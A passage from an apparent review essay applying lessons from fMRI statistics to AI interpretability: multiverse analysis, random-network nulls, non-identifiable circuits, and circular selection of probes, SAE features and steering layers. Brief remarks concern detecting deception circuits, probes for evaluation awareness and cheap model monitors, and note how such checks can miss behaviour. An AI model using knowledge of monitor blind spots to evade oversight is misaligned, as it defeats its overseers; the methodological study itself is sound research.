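Agreement also tended to be highest where earlier research had already established the answer. This may be because those effects are large, but teams that knew what to expect may also have adjusted their analysis until they found it, as Carp feared. The study can't separate the two explanations. Yücel and colleagues name the handling of poor-quality data, the model of the brain's response and the statistical tests as the main sources of disagreement. That claim is stronger than their evidence supports, because no pipeline choice remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

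### Running every defensible analysis

Recruiting dozens of teams is rarely practical, but one team can run many analyses itself. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel proposed the *multiverse analysis*, which runs the analysis in every defensible way and reports how the conclusion varies. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who had written *False-Positive Psychology*, described a similar method in *Specification Curve Analysis* (2020), which adds a test of all the results together.

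1. List every choice between the raw data and the result, with the options that other researchers would accept.
2. Drop the combinations that nobody could defend. Simonsohn and colleagues keep a specification only if it tests the research question, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another.
3. Run all the remaining specifications.
4. Show all the results. A *specification curve* plots the estimates from smallest to largest and marks below each one the choices that produced it.
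5. Test the results jointly, by checking how often data with no effect would produce a set of results this strong.

Take an invented study in which 60 volunteers drink either coffee or decaf, at random, and then press a button whenever a light comes on. The analyst has to decide which presses are too fast to be real reactions (under 100 or under 200 milliseconds), whether to use each person's mean or median time, and whether to exclude people who slept badly. That makes eight specifications:

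| Drop times under | Average | Volunteers | Coffee group faster by | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | Median | All | 4 ms | 0.50 |
| 200 ms | Median | All | 5 ms | 0.40 |
| 100 ms | Mean | All | 7 ms | 0.24 |
| 200 ms | Mean | All | 9 ms | 0.13 |
| 100 ms | Median | Slept well | 11 ms | 0.14 |
| 200 ms | Median | Slept well | 12 ms | 0.11 |
| 100 ms | Mean | Slept well | 16 ms | 0.03 |
| 200 ms | Mean | Slept well | 18 ms | 0.02 |

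An analyst who ran only the last analysis could justify every choice and would report that coffee speeds people up by 18 milliseconds. Across the full table, the median estimate is 10 milliseconds and two of the eight results are significant. Excluding the bad sleepers raises the average estimate by 8 milliseconds, while changing the cut-off moves it by only 1.5.

For the joint test, the analyst shuffles the "coffee" and "decaf" labels among the volunteers and runs all eight specifications again. Shuffling removes any real effect of coffee. Suppose the median estimate is at least 10 milliseconds in either direction in 120 of 1,000 shuffles. The joint *p*-value is then 0.12, which is weak evidence that coffee has any effect.

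### Objections and limits

Poor specifications can hide a good result. If only one of the eight analyses handles the data properly, the median mostly reflects the other seven. The method can't detect this because, as Lefort-Besnard and colleagues note, a multiverse analysis assumes that every pipeline in it suits the question. Including the four fMRI teams that modelled gains wrongly would have mixed an error with defensible choices. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues suggest checking pipelines on simulated data, where the right answer is known. A specification curve also lets critics see which choice changes the result and argue about that choice. But whoever chooses the analyses can still add insensitive ones to weaken a finding, or near-copies of a favourable one to support it. Fixing the list before seeing any results, as in preregistration, leaves less room for this.

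Some specifications address a different question. Coffee may help rested people more than tired ones, so the estimates for everyone and for good sleepers could both be right. It therefore makes sense to run a separate multiverse for each question. In the coffee study, this gives an average of about 14 milliseconds for good sleepers and 6 for everyone, though 60 people are too few to tell whether the difference is real. Mahale's circuit specifications have the same problem, since some ablate with zeros and others with averages.

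The specifications are also not independent samples. All eight coffee estimates are positive, and eight independent coin tosses would all come up heads only once in 256 attempts. But all eight analyses use largely the same volunteers, so if the coffee group happened to contain quicker people, every estimate would be too high. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues adapt a standard way of combining results to allow for this. When *K* specifications all correlate equally with one another, at ρ, and their average *z*-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) is $\bar z$, their formula becomes:

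$$Z = \frac{\bar z}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}}}$$

The eight *z*-scores average 1.47. Treating them as independent (ρ = 0) gives *Z* = 4.2 and a *p*-value of about 0.00003. With a more realistic correlation of 0.8, *Z* is 1.6 and *p* is about 0.11, close to the *p*-value from shuffling. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues also offer a version that gives less weight to near-duplicate pipelines so that they don't dominate the result. But this version gives more weight to unusual pipelines, including any that are unusual because of a mistake.

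The computation required limits how many pipelines a multiverse analysis can run in practice. In *A guided multiverse study of neuroimaging analyses*, Dafflon, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) studied how well 544 pipelines could predict people's ages from brain scans. They ran 50 and used a statistical model to estimate the performance of the whole set. The estimates correlated with the true performance at about 0.40, which is enough to find promising areas of the set but not to predict how well a particular untested pipeline would do.

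Even a complete multiverse analysis cannot correct a fault that all its specifications share, such as an unusual group of volunteers or a circular selection of voxels.

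## Do the lessons of fMRI apply to a network whose every number can be read?

Much of the trouble with fMRI came from indirect, noisy measurements of too few people, and recruiting another hundred volunteers is slow and expensive. Interpretability researchers have none of these problems, so they could reasonably doubt that they have much to learn from brain imaging.

### What interpretability researchers have that neuroscientists lack

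A researcher can read every activation in a network directly. Running the same prompt through the same model twice gives the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences, so there is no equivalent of scanner noise.

Interpretability researchers can also get fresh data easily. Carp's 34,560 brain maps all came from the same 13 people, whereas Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 IOI sentences from templates and could have generated 100,000 more the same way.

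Interventions on a network are exact. An fMRI study can show that a region is active when people hold back a button press, but not that they need the region to do it. In a network, researchers can directly test whether a behavior depends on a single attention head by patching or ablating that head.

Null models are also easy to build. A network with random weights has certainly learned nothing, whereas critics of Eklund and colleagues could object that resting scans might contain a real shared signal. Even *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after the fMRI experiment, accepts that interpretability is better placed than other sciences in these respects.

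### What full access does not solve

Researchers can measure a network's activations without noise, but they can't run every prompt the model might be given. They therefore measure an effect on a sample of prompts and generalise to the rest.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, measured how often this goes wrong on the IOI task. They used GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. In each model, they took the 14 most influential heads and calculated exactly how often patching each of the 16,384 possible subsets switched the model to the other answer across 2,048 pairs of prompts. They then simulated a researcher who tries the small subsets on a random batch of prompts and announces a circuit if any of them passes a threshold. When the best subset's true rate was half a percentage point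 below the threshold, the researcher still announced a circuit 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

An error of half a percentage point is small, and larger ones would be rarer. But it comes from picking the best of many candidates, which also produced the inflated correlations in fMRI.

The number of candidates is also vast. Neuroscientists usually test voxels one at a time, while interpretability researchers often look for combinations of components. The larger models that He and colleagues studied had up to 10<sup>26</sup> sets of heads to consider. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, proposes that statisticians develop multiple-testing corrections for researchers who screen thousands of neurons. It also notes that interpretability researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete.

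Finally, several explanations may fit equally well. If two explanations predict the same result for every experiment a researcher runs, more prompts won't separate them. Knowing the network's wiring doesn't necessarily show which explanation is right either. *FlyHack* (2026) examined an artificial network whose connections follow a map of a fly's visual system. Which circuits met its criterion still depended on how the researcher represented a circuit and which trained copy of the network they analysed.

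So better measurement removes only one source of false findings. Whether the others matter in practice depends on how often interpretability methods lead researchers to find things that aren't there.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in November 2026, proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. To do this, they have to specify three things:

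- $\mu$, the questions that the explanation should answer, such as "what would the output be without this head?", and how much weight each one gets
- $\mathcal{E}$, the explanations they are willing to consider, such as all linear probes or all circuits
- $D$, a measure of how far a predicted answer is from the true one

The error of an explanation $e$ is then its average error over the questions:

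$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\right]$$

An explanation can go wrong in four ways, which the IOI task can illustrate.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The researcher has too little data to find the best explanation | A different batch of prompts gives a different circuit |
| Misspecification | No explanation under consideration fits well | The probe is linear, but the model encodes the name in a non-linear way |
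| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits both give the right names |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The measurement is sound but supports a different conclusion | A probe can read the name, and the researcher concludes that the model uses it |

Collecting more prompts fixes only estimation error. The paper argues that non-identifiability is the root cause of most published failures, which seems too strong. When a probe reads sentiment from a BERT with randomised weights, for example, the accuracy it reports can be correct. The mistake is to conclude that BERT learned about sentiment in training, which looks more like a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed than a case of non-identifiability.

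Non-identifiability has two sources. One is *underspecification*, where the researcher considers a class of explanations so flexible that many of them fit. The main remedy is to allow fewer explanations. The other is *overdetermination*, where the network has several routes to the same output, each sufficient alone. The remedy for this is to run more kinds of experiment.

The paper gives a minimal example of overdetermination. A network receives an input *X*, which is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy *X*, and the network outputs 1 if either of them is 1, so its output always equals *X*. If a researcher ablates B to zero, A alone still gives the right output every time, so A looks like a complete circuit. B alone also passes this test, as do A and B together. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the pair but doesn't decide between A and B.

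The researcher can break the tie by setting A to 1 while *X* is 0. The real network outputs 1, but an explanation containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation containing only A in the same way, so only the explanation with both components remains. The backup heads in the IOI circuit are a real example of this redundancy. In a large network, though, a researcher doesn't know in advance which interventions will reveal the redundant routes.

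### Comparing a network with random copies of itself

To guard against dead salmons, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a *Monte Carlo test*, which estimates the null distribution by simulation. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy. They then apply the same method to *B* randomised copies of the network and count how many, *k*, score at least as high:

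$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on the trained network, and the researcher trains the same kind of probe on 20 randomised copies. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 21, so it would come first once in 21 times. If all 20 copies score below 80%, *p* is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just significant at the 5% level. If one copy reaches 80%, *p* rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant. With 100 copies, the result is still significant if up to four reach 80%.

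Even if the copies have fully random weights, a dead salmon can survive a single test up to 5% of the time, although according to the paper none can. A researcher who tests each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads against 20 copies should expect about seven false positives. Dividing the 5% threshold by 144 would correct for this, but it would require at least 2,879 copies. The researcher could instead record the best head's score in each random copy and compare those scores with that of the best head in the trained network, which needs only 20 copies. The permutation test for fMRI worked the same way, using the largest cluster in each shuffle.

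The paper applies the test to three probes, with 100 random copies each time. The first is a linear probe that predicts the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from each layer of BERT. It beat random guessing by a wide margin on every layer of the trained model, but it didn't score significantly higher on any layer than on the random copies. This doesn't show that there is no difference, and the trained model's advantage over the copies grew in later layers.

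For the second, probes identified parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers scored significantly higher than the random copies, and they beat the copies by much less than they beat always guessing the most common label. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model, and remains after passing through random layers.

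The third repeated an experiment by Gurnee and Tegmark, who looked for signs that language models contain a map of the world. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations their names produced in Pythia-160m, an open language model. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The measure was *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average location. The embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model differed from the random copies by about 25 standard deviations, which is too much to be chance.

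The model therefore learns something about geography in its later layers, but much of what the probe finds was already in the embeddings. Without the comparison with the random copies, a reader would attribute everything the probe finds to the later layers.

### What other methods find in random networks

Probes are easy to criticise because they only read information. But more elaborate methods also produce convincing results on networks that have learned nothing.

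Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. An SAE has too many features for people to label, so researchers usually use a language model. This model reads passages on which a feature is active, writes a label, and then uses the label to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activate the feature. The feature gets a high score if these judgements are accurate.

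The team scored 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smaller models. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

The example features suggest why. One feature from an untrained network was active on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". Features like these are easy to label, and a random network can produce them because the same word always enters it as the same numbers. In the later layers of trained networks, features were active on a wider variety of words, and some also had accurate labels, a combination that the random networks lacked. Heap and colleagues' evidence therefore suggests that SAEs do find something of value in trained models, but it also shows that a high average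 score is poor evidence of this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers a different comparison, in which the model is trained but the SAE's dictionary is random.

*Causal abstraction* is more demanding because it tests an explanation by intervening. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, including its intermediate steps. For the IOI task, one step might record whether the person giving the object is the first or second name in the sentence. The researcher looks for the part of the activations that holds this step's result, copies that part from one run into another, and checks whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

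Because the information might be spread over many neurons, researchers train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, and then swap some of those coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm fits any network perfectly if the map can be any reversible function. The most important assumption is that the activations still contain all the information in the prompt. A flexible enough map can then compute the right answer itself and change the activations so that the network outputs it.

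The proof assumes that the network can do the task, but in experiments the maps reached high accuracy even when it couldn't, which is an extreme form of underspecification. On the IOI task, Pythia models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, the accuracy was already above 80% before training.

Two of the team's other results suggest partial safeguards. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data, so testing on held-out names would have exposed the false finding. When the team allowed only linear maps, accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own ability to do the task.

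Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that a linear map can combine one direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They made Pythia-1b appear to choose between "is" and "are" based on whether the subject was a man or a woman, a rule that no competent model of English follows.

Their more worrying example is one a researcher might believe. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. The team found two dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations that seemed to represent this "carry the one" step, since swapping one of them changed the tens digit as expected. But removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on such sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model hardly seems to need them, although other components may have compensated.

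### What each null can rule out

Random weights are only one kind of null, and each kind supports a different conclusion.

| Null | What a better score than the null shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The result depends on training | Whether the model uses what the method found |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The later layers add something to the embeddings | Whether the model uses it |
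| Randomly rotated activations | The result depends on particular neurons or directions | Whether training produced the result |
| Shuffled labels | The activations really are related to the property | Whether the relation comes straight from the input words |
| A random direction with a typical spread | This direction affects the output more than an ordinary one | Whether the same fitting procedure would find an equally strong direction for meaningless labels |

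Rotating the activations preserves the distances and angles between them but mixes the individual neurons together. This is a good null for the claim that a particular neuron represents a concept. It is useless as a null for an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same accuracy.

Shuffling the labels is a good check on whether a probe is merely fitting noise. But the sentiment probe on a randomised BERT would pass this check, since the input words carry sentiment. To claim that the model *learned* something, a researcher also needs to compare the probe's results with those from a model with random weights.

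*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compared two controls for interventions, shuffled labels and a random direction drawn to match the typical spread of the activations. Shuffled labels were the stricter test, and only they separated the real effect from an artifact of the fitting procedure.

The choice of null is therefore another researcher degree of freedom. Even "random weights" can mean different things. Heap and colleagues used both the weights that the Pythia models started with and new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. On some measures, the new weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the starting weights did. Since several of these nulls need no retraining and at most one run of the model, a researcher can usually report more than one.

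Passing null controls is still not enough to validate a feature's label. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) counted a feature as representing a concept if it was active unusually often when the concept was present. This criterion correctly rejected every null feature, but when the researchers ablated the features that had passed, only some had the effect on the model that their labels implied.

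### More than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network

A null model can show that a finding is not an accident of the method, but not that it is the only explanation that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how many explanations there might be, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

Their main example is a network that computes *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers with three neurons each. The team tried both of the usual ways to explain a network.

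Their first approach was to find circuits and then interpret them. They tested every possible part of the network on its own, with the rest deleted, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. The circuits had an average of 536 readings each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

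They also worked in the other direction, choosing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. They wrote down two ways to build XOR from simpler gates and searched for groups of neurons that could act as each gate. Both algorithms reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit.

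The disagreement is somewhat smaller than these totals suggest, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. But the two XOR algorithms differ in substance, and the standard test could not distinguish between them.

It is less clear how far this applies to language models. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model does many tasks with the same components, so it might also have fewer. But the team found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

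The exact search by He and colleagues is the best evidence that explanations can be unique. They looked for the smallest set of heads that, when patched at the last token, switches the IOI answer more than 90% of the time. In each of the five models that differed only by seed, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was enough. In GPT-2 small, the smallest set had three heads. So a precise, narrow question can have a single answer, though finding which heads carry the answer at the end is a much smaller question than how the model works it out.

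### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers would say that all these failures come from particular methods, and that better methods will fix them. A test designed by He and colleagues provides some support for this. It samples prompts until the evidence for a claim is strong enough, with at most a 5% chance of certifying a false claim. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, it certified 220 of 223 claims about how many heads are enough for a task, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. In 3,600 trials on claims that were false by half a percentage point, it certified none.

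*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that most of the proposed fixes, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are statistical remedies under other names, and that researchers would apply them more consistently if they recognised this. The reply is convincing, and the new test, which deals thoroughly with estimation error, is a good example. However, showing that one set of two heads is enough doesn't rule out other sets that would also be enough.

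A second objection is *mechanistic realism*, the view that a network really does implement one particular algorithm, whether or not researchers can identify it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides the usual theory of what "implementing an algorithm" means. Realism may well be right, but realists especially need identifiability, because they want to know which algorithm is the true one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a perfect match between algorithm and network doesn't even determine where each step takes place. Choosing the simplest explanation helps, but it could not break the tie between A and B.

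The most practical objection is that explanations only have to be useful. If a steering vector reliably makes a model more honest, an engineer may not care whether the model uses that direction on its own. Méloux and colleagues consider this position reasonable and point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. A claim of usefulness still has to be tested against a null, because a random vector of the same size might have worked just as well.

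For AI safety, whether the lessons of fMRI apply depends on the claim. An engineer who says that steering reduces lying can test that directly and doesn't need a unique explanation. An auditor who finds a deception circuit inactive and concludes that the model isn't being deceptive assumes that no other circuit could produce the same behaviour.

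## When is an interpretability finding tested on the data that produced it?

Even a researcher who runs a null model can pick out a result because it scored well, then present the same score as evidence for it. In fMRI, this usually meant choosing voxels and measuring them with the same scans. Interpretability researchers can also reuse the metric, the sentence template, or the examples that gave a feature its name. The IOI task has room for all of these:

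| What the researcher reuses | Example | Would new prompts expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts | Pick the head with the largest effect on 100 sentences and report that effect | Yes |
| The best setting | Try a steering vector at all 12 layers and report the strongest result | Yes, if the researcher fixes the layer first |
| The metric | Search for the circuit with the highest logit difference, then cite its logit difference as proof | No |
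| The template | Find a circuit on one sentence and test it on the same sentence with other names | Only prompts with a different structure |
| The top examples | Label a feature "repeated name" from its ten strongest sentences, then check the label on similar ones | Only a wider range of text |
| Existing knowledge | Announce that a probe can read the repeated name, which is printed in the prompt | No |

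Testing a result on new prompts shows whether it depended on sampling noise in the original ones. But the template, the metric and the researcher's idea of what a feature means stay the same, so a result that is wrong because of one of them will look just as good on the new prompts.

### The best of 16,384 meaningless features

A researcher looking for the SAE feature for deception has 100 deceptive prompts, 100 honest ones and a dictionary of 16,384 features, the size used in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026). They compare each feature's average activation on the two sets and keep the feature with the largest difference. Assume that the features are all unrelated to deception and independent of each other, and that their activations are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1.

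With *n* prompts per class, the difference between two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.141 for 100 prompts. Dividing a feature's difference by 0.141 gives its *z*-score. One meaningless feature in 16,384 should exceed 3.84 by chance. The largest *z*-score is sometimes well above that level and seldom far below it, so its average is slightly higher. With *N* features, a good approximation is:

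$$E[z_{\max}] \approx \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{0.56}{N}\right) = 3.98$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying 3.98 by the standard error gives an apparent difference of 0.56 standard deviations. The *AUROC* is the chance that a random deceptive prompt activates the feature more than a random honest one does, so guessing gives 0.5. For this feature it is:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\max}}{\sqrt{n}}\right) = \Phi(0.398) \approx 0.65$$

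The same feature will average a difference of zero and an AUROC of 0.5 on new prompts, even though a *z*-score of 4, taken alone, looks conclusive (*p* ≈ 0.00003).

| Prompts per class | Apparent difference (standard deviations) | Apparent AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

Using more prompts shrinks the apparent effect, but its *z*-score stays near 4 at every sample size. A researcher who looks only at significance will therefore get a false positive just as often with 10,000 prompts as with 100, unless they correct for the number of features. Quadrupling the dictionary to 65,536 features raises the best *z*-score only to 4.3.

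In real dictionaries, many features overlap, which lowers the expected maximum, and most are inactive on most prompts, which makes the normal approximation poor. Some features will also be truly related to the concept, but selection exaggerates their measured effects too. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this exaggeration, derived for systems that keep the best of several proposed changes. If a share $h^2$ of the variation between the candidates' measured effects is real, only that share of the winner's lead over the average is real. With $h^2$ at one half, a selected feature that measured 0.8 above average should be about 0.4 above average on new prompts.

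### How much splitting the data changes

Several recent studies chose their settings on one set of data, tested them on another, and reported how the results differed from choosing settings on the test data. The difference was often small. An earlier analysis for *GateWatch* (2026), which compares ways to monitor language models with little compute, had chosen each method's settings by test accuracy. Choosing them on separate validation data lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. A probe built on 16,000 SAE features dropped from 82.60% to 81.66%, and the order of the methods stayed the same. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), picking the best of 12 layers on the test data raised a probe's accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019.

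Choosing the best of 12 layers inflates a score by chance much less than choosing the best of 16,384 features, especially when neighbouring layers give nearly the same result. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) found that the top three candidate layers usually differed by less than 0.015 on its measure. Its test scores still differed from its validation scores by 4.3% on average and 14.1% at most, though the largest gap may be mostly due to a small number of test runs.

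Claims about which layer is best are more fragile. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) probed networks that process recordings of brain waves. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer had appeared to beat the network's output only because it was chosen on the test data, while in 11 others the middle layer's advantage was real.

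Circular selection can also hide a weakness. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical text and tested them on other styles, such as clinical notes. AUROC fell by 0.095 on average when the best layer for each style was picked using the test results, but by 0.160 when the layer was chosen using only textbook text, which is all that someone deploying the probe might have.

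Researchers sometimes present one measurement as two. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looked for probes that detect whether a prompt is a test of the model. It ranked each probe's best layer by AUROC on one dataset, then cited the chosen probe's score of 0.816 on that dataset as further validation. That score had already been used to choose the probe, so citing it again adds no evidence. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the result, because random control probes scored 0.517.

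### Reporting the strongest steering result

Steering experiments are prone to the same mistake because researchers usually have to try several layers and strengths to get any effect. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Contrastive Activation Addition, a steering method, tried every layer and chose the one with the largest effect. This is a sensible way to choose a layer, but the effect then needs to be measured again on other prompts. The 2026 study used only training transcripts to choose its block of five neighbouring layers.

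Researchers can also choose the layer without looking at the steering results. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranked layers by a separation score called *d′*. With one way of building the vectors, the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 89% of the best layer's improvement in a full sweep. Some of the 11% gap may be selection bias, because the sweep chose its best layer using the same test scores that measured the improvement.

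*What Would Falsify It?* gave models a hint naming a wrong answer, then tested whether a direction representing the hint affected how they explained their answers. It used a stricter design, developing its methods on one set of questions, using a second set to choose where to intervene, and analysing a third only once. It never chose a location by how well the intervention worked there. A direction fitted to shuffled hint labels still reproduced 61% to 76% of the strongest effect. Splitting the data could not remove this part of the effect, because it came from the fitting procedure and so recurred on new questions.

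### When the search and the test share a metric

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts with the whole computation graph and works backwards from the output. It replaces each edge's activation with its value from a corrupted prompt and permanently deletes the edge if the replacement changes the chosen metric by less than a threshold.

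When Conmy and colleagues searched for IOI circuits with a high logit difference, some of the smaller circuits they found scored above 15, while the full model scored 4.11 on their sentences. Those circuits are better at the task than the model they are supposed to explain. GPT-2 small contains heads that lower the score of the right name, and a search that rewards a high logit difference will leave them out. New sentences would probably give the same inflated scores, because the circuits really do behave that way, but a different metric reveals the problem. The team came to prefer the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the model's over the whole vocabulary, so overshooting counts as an error.

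*Query Circuits* (2025) uses the same metric and data to select a circuit and to evaluate it. It tries to explain how a model answers one prompt, and generates candidate circuits from paraphrases of that prompt. It then selects a circuit that recovers the model's performance on the original prompt. With enough candidates, one may do so by chance, so the selected circuit's recovery score is weak evidence that the model uses it. Testing the circuit on paraphrases left out of the search would be more informative.

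### New names in an old sentence

Most held-out prompts come from the same source as the prompts used for selection. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), for example, chose SAE features using 200 pairs of answers in each of seven domains and set aside 50 prompts from each domain. Testing on those prompts guards against sampling noise, but it can't show whether the features work in other domains.

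Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how well circuits transfer between variants of a task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two, or in the passive voice. For each variant, they found a circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 held-out prompts of the same variant, then on related variants. They counted a transfer as failed only if the loss was larger than sampling noise could explain.

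The two circuits each worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one of them did, and in 7 neither did. For IOI, 3 of 21 pairs transferred both ways, none of them in GPT-2 small. In another task, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. A circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Testing it only on held-out questions about the first item would not have revealed this drop.

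A circuit found on mixed variants can pass a held-out test on varied prompts because it contains several mechanisms, even if the researcher describes it as one. Rai and colleagues combined the box task with addition and searched for a single circuit. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. About 98% of the combined circuit's edges also appeared in one or both of the circuits found for the tasks separately.

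*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also found that different templates for subject–verb agreement produced two distinct groups of circuits in GPT-2 small. It suggests that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) intervened on another agreement circuit and moved the model's preference 83% of the way to the target on the original template. The figure was 82% with new subjects, 85% with new verbs, and 81% to 88% for most of six rearrangements of the sentence. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the instructions to a model that grades sentences changed the circuit about as much as resampling the data did.

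A researcher can get a better test by holding out whole kinds of prompts. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) looked for features that react consistently when someone adds irrelevant context to a prompt or reformats it. On held-out edits, the chosen features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random features from the same candidate pool. Most of their tests used new examples of the same types of edits, but they also held out entire types and found the overall pattern persisted.

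### A neuron that seemed to be about songs

Researchers knew before sparse autoencoders became popular that a label can depend on the dataset used to choose it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of individual neurons in BERT by reading the sentences that activated each one most. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a bag or pocket.

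Two people read sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both readers saw a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Sets from random directions in BERT's activations had patterns about as often as sets from neurons, at 82%.

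Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in one dataset can be about something different from those in another. Testing the song label on a held-out half of the Quora questions would probably have confirmed it. The researchers discovered the illusion only because they tried other kinds of text.

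The same weakness affects some current scores for SAE features. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o reads a feature's top passages and uses them both to describe the feature and to score its interpretability. The researchers checked its judgements against human annotators', but agreement about the top passages does not show what the feature does elsewhere. A better check is to write new text from the label and see whether it activates the feature. In an example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), text written from the existing label "web development instructions" did not activate the feature, which responded to material about the programming language Dart.

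### Discovering what was already known

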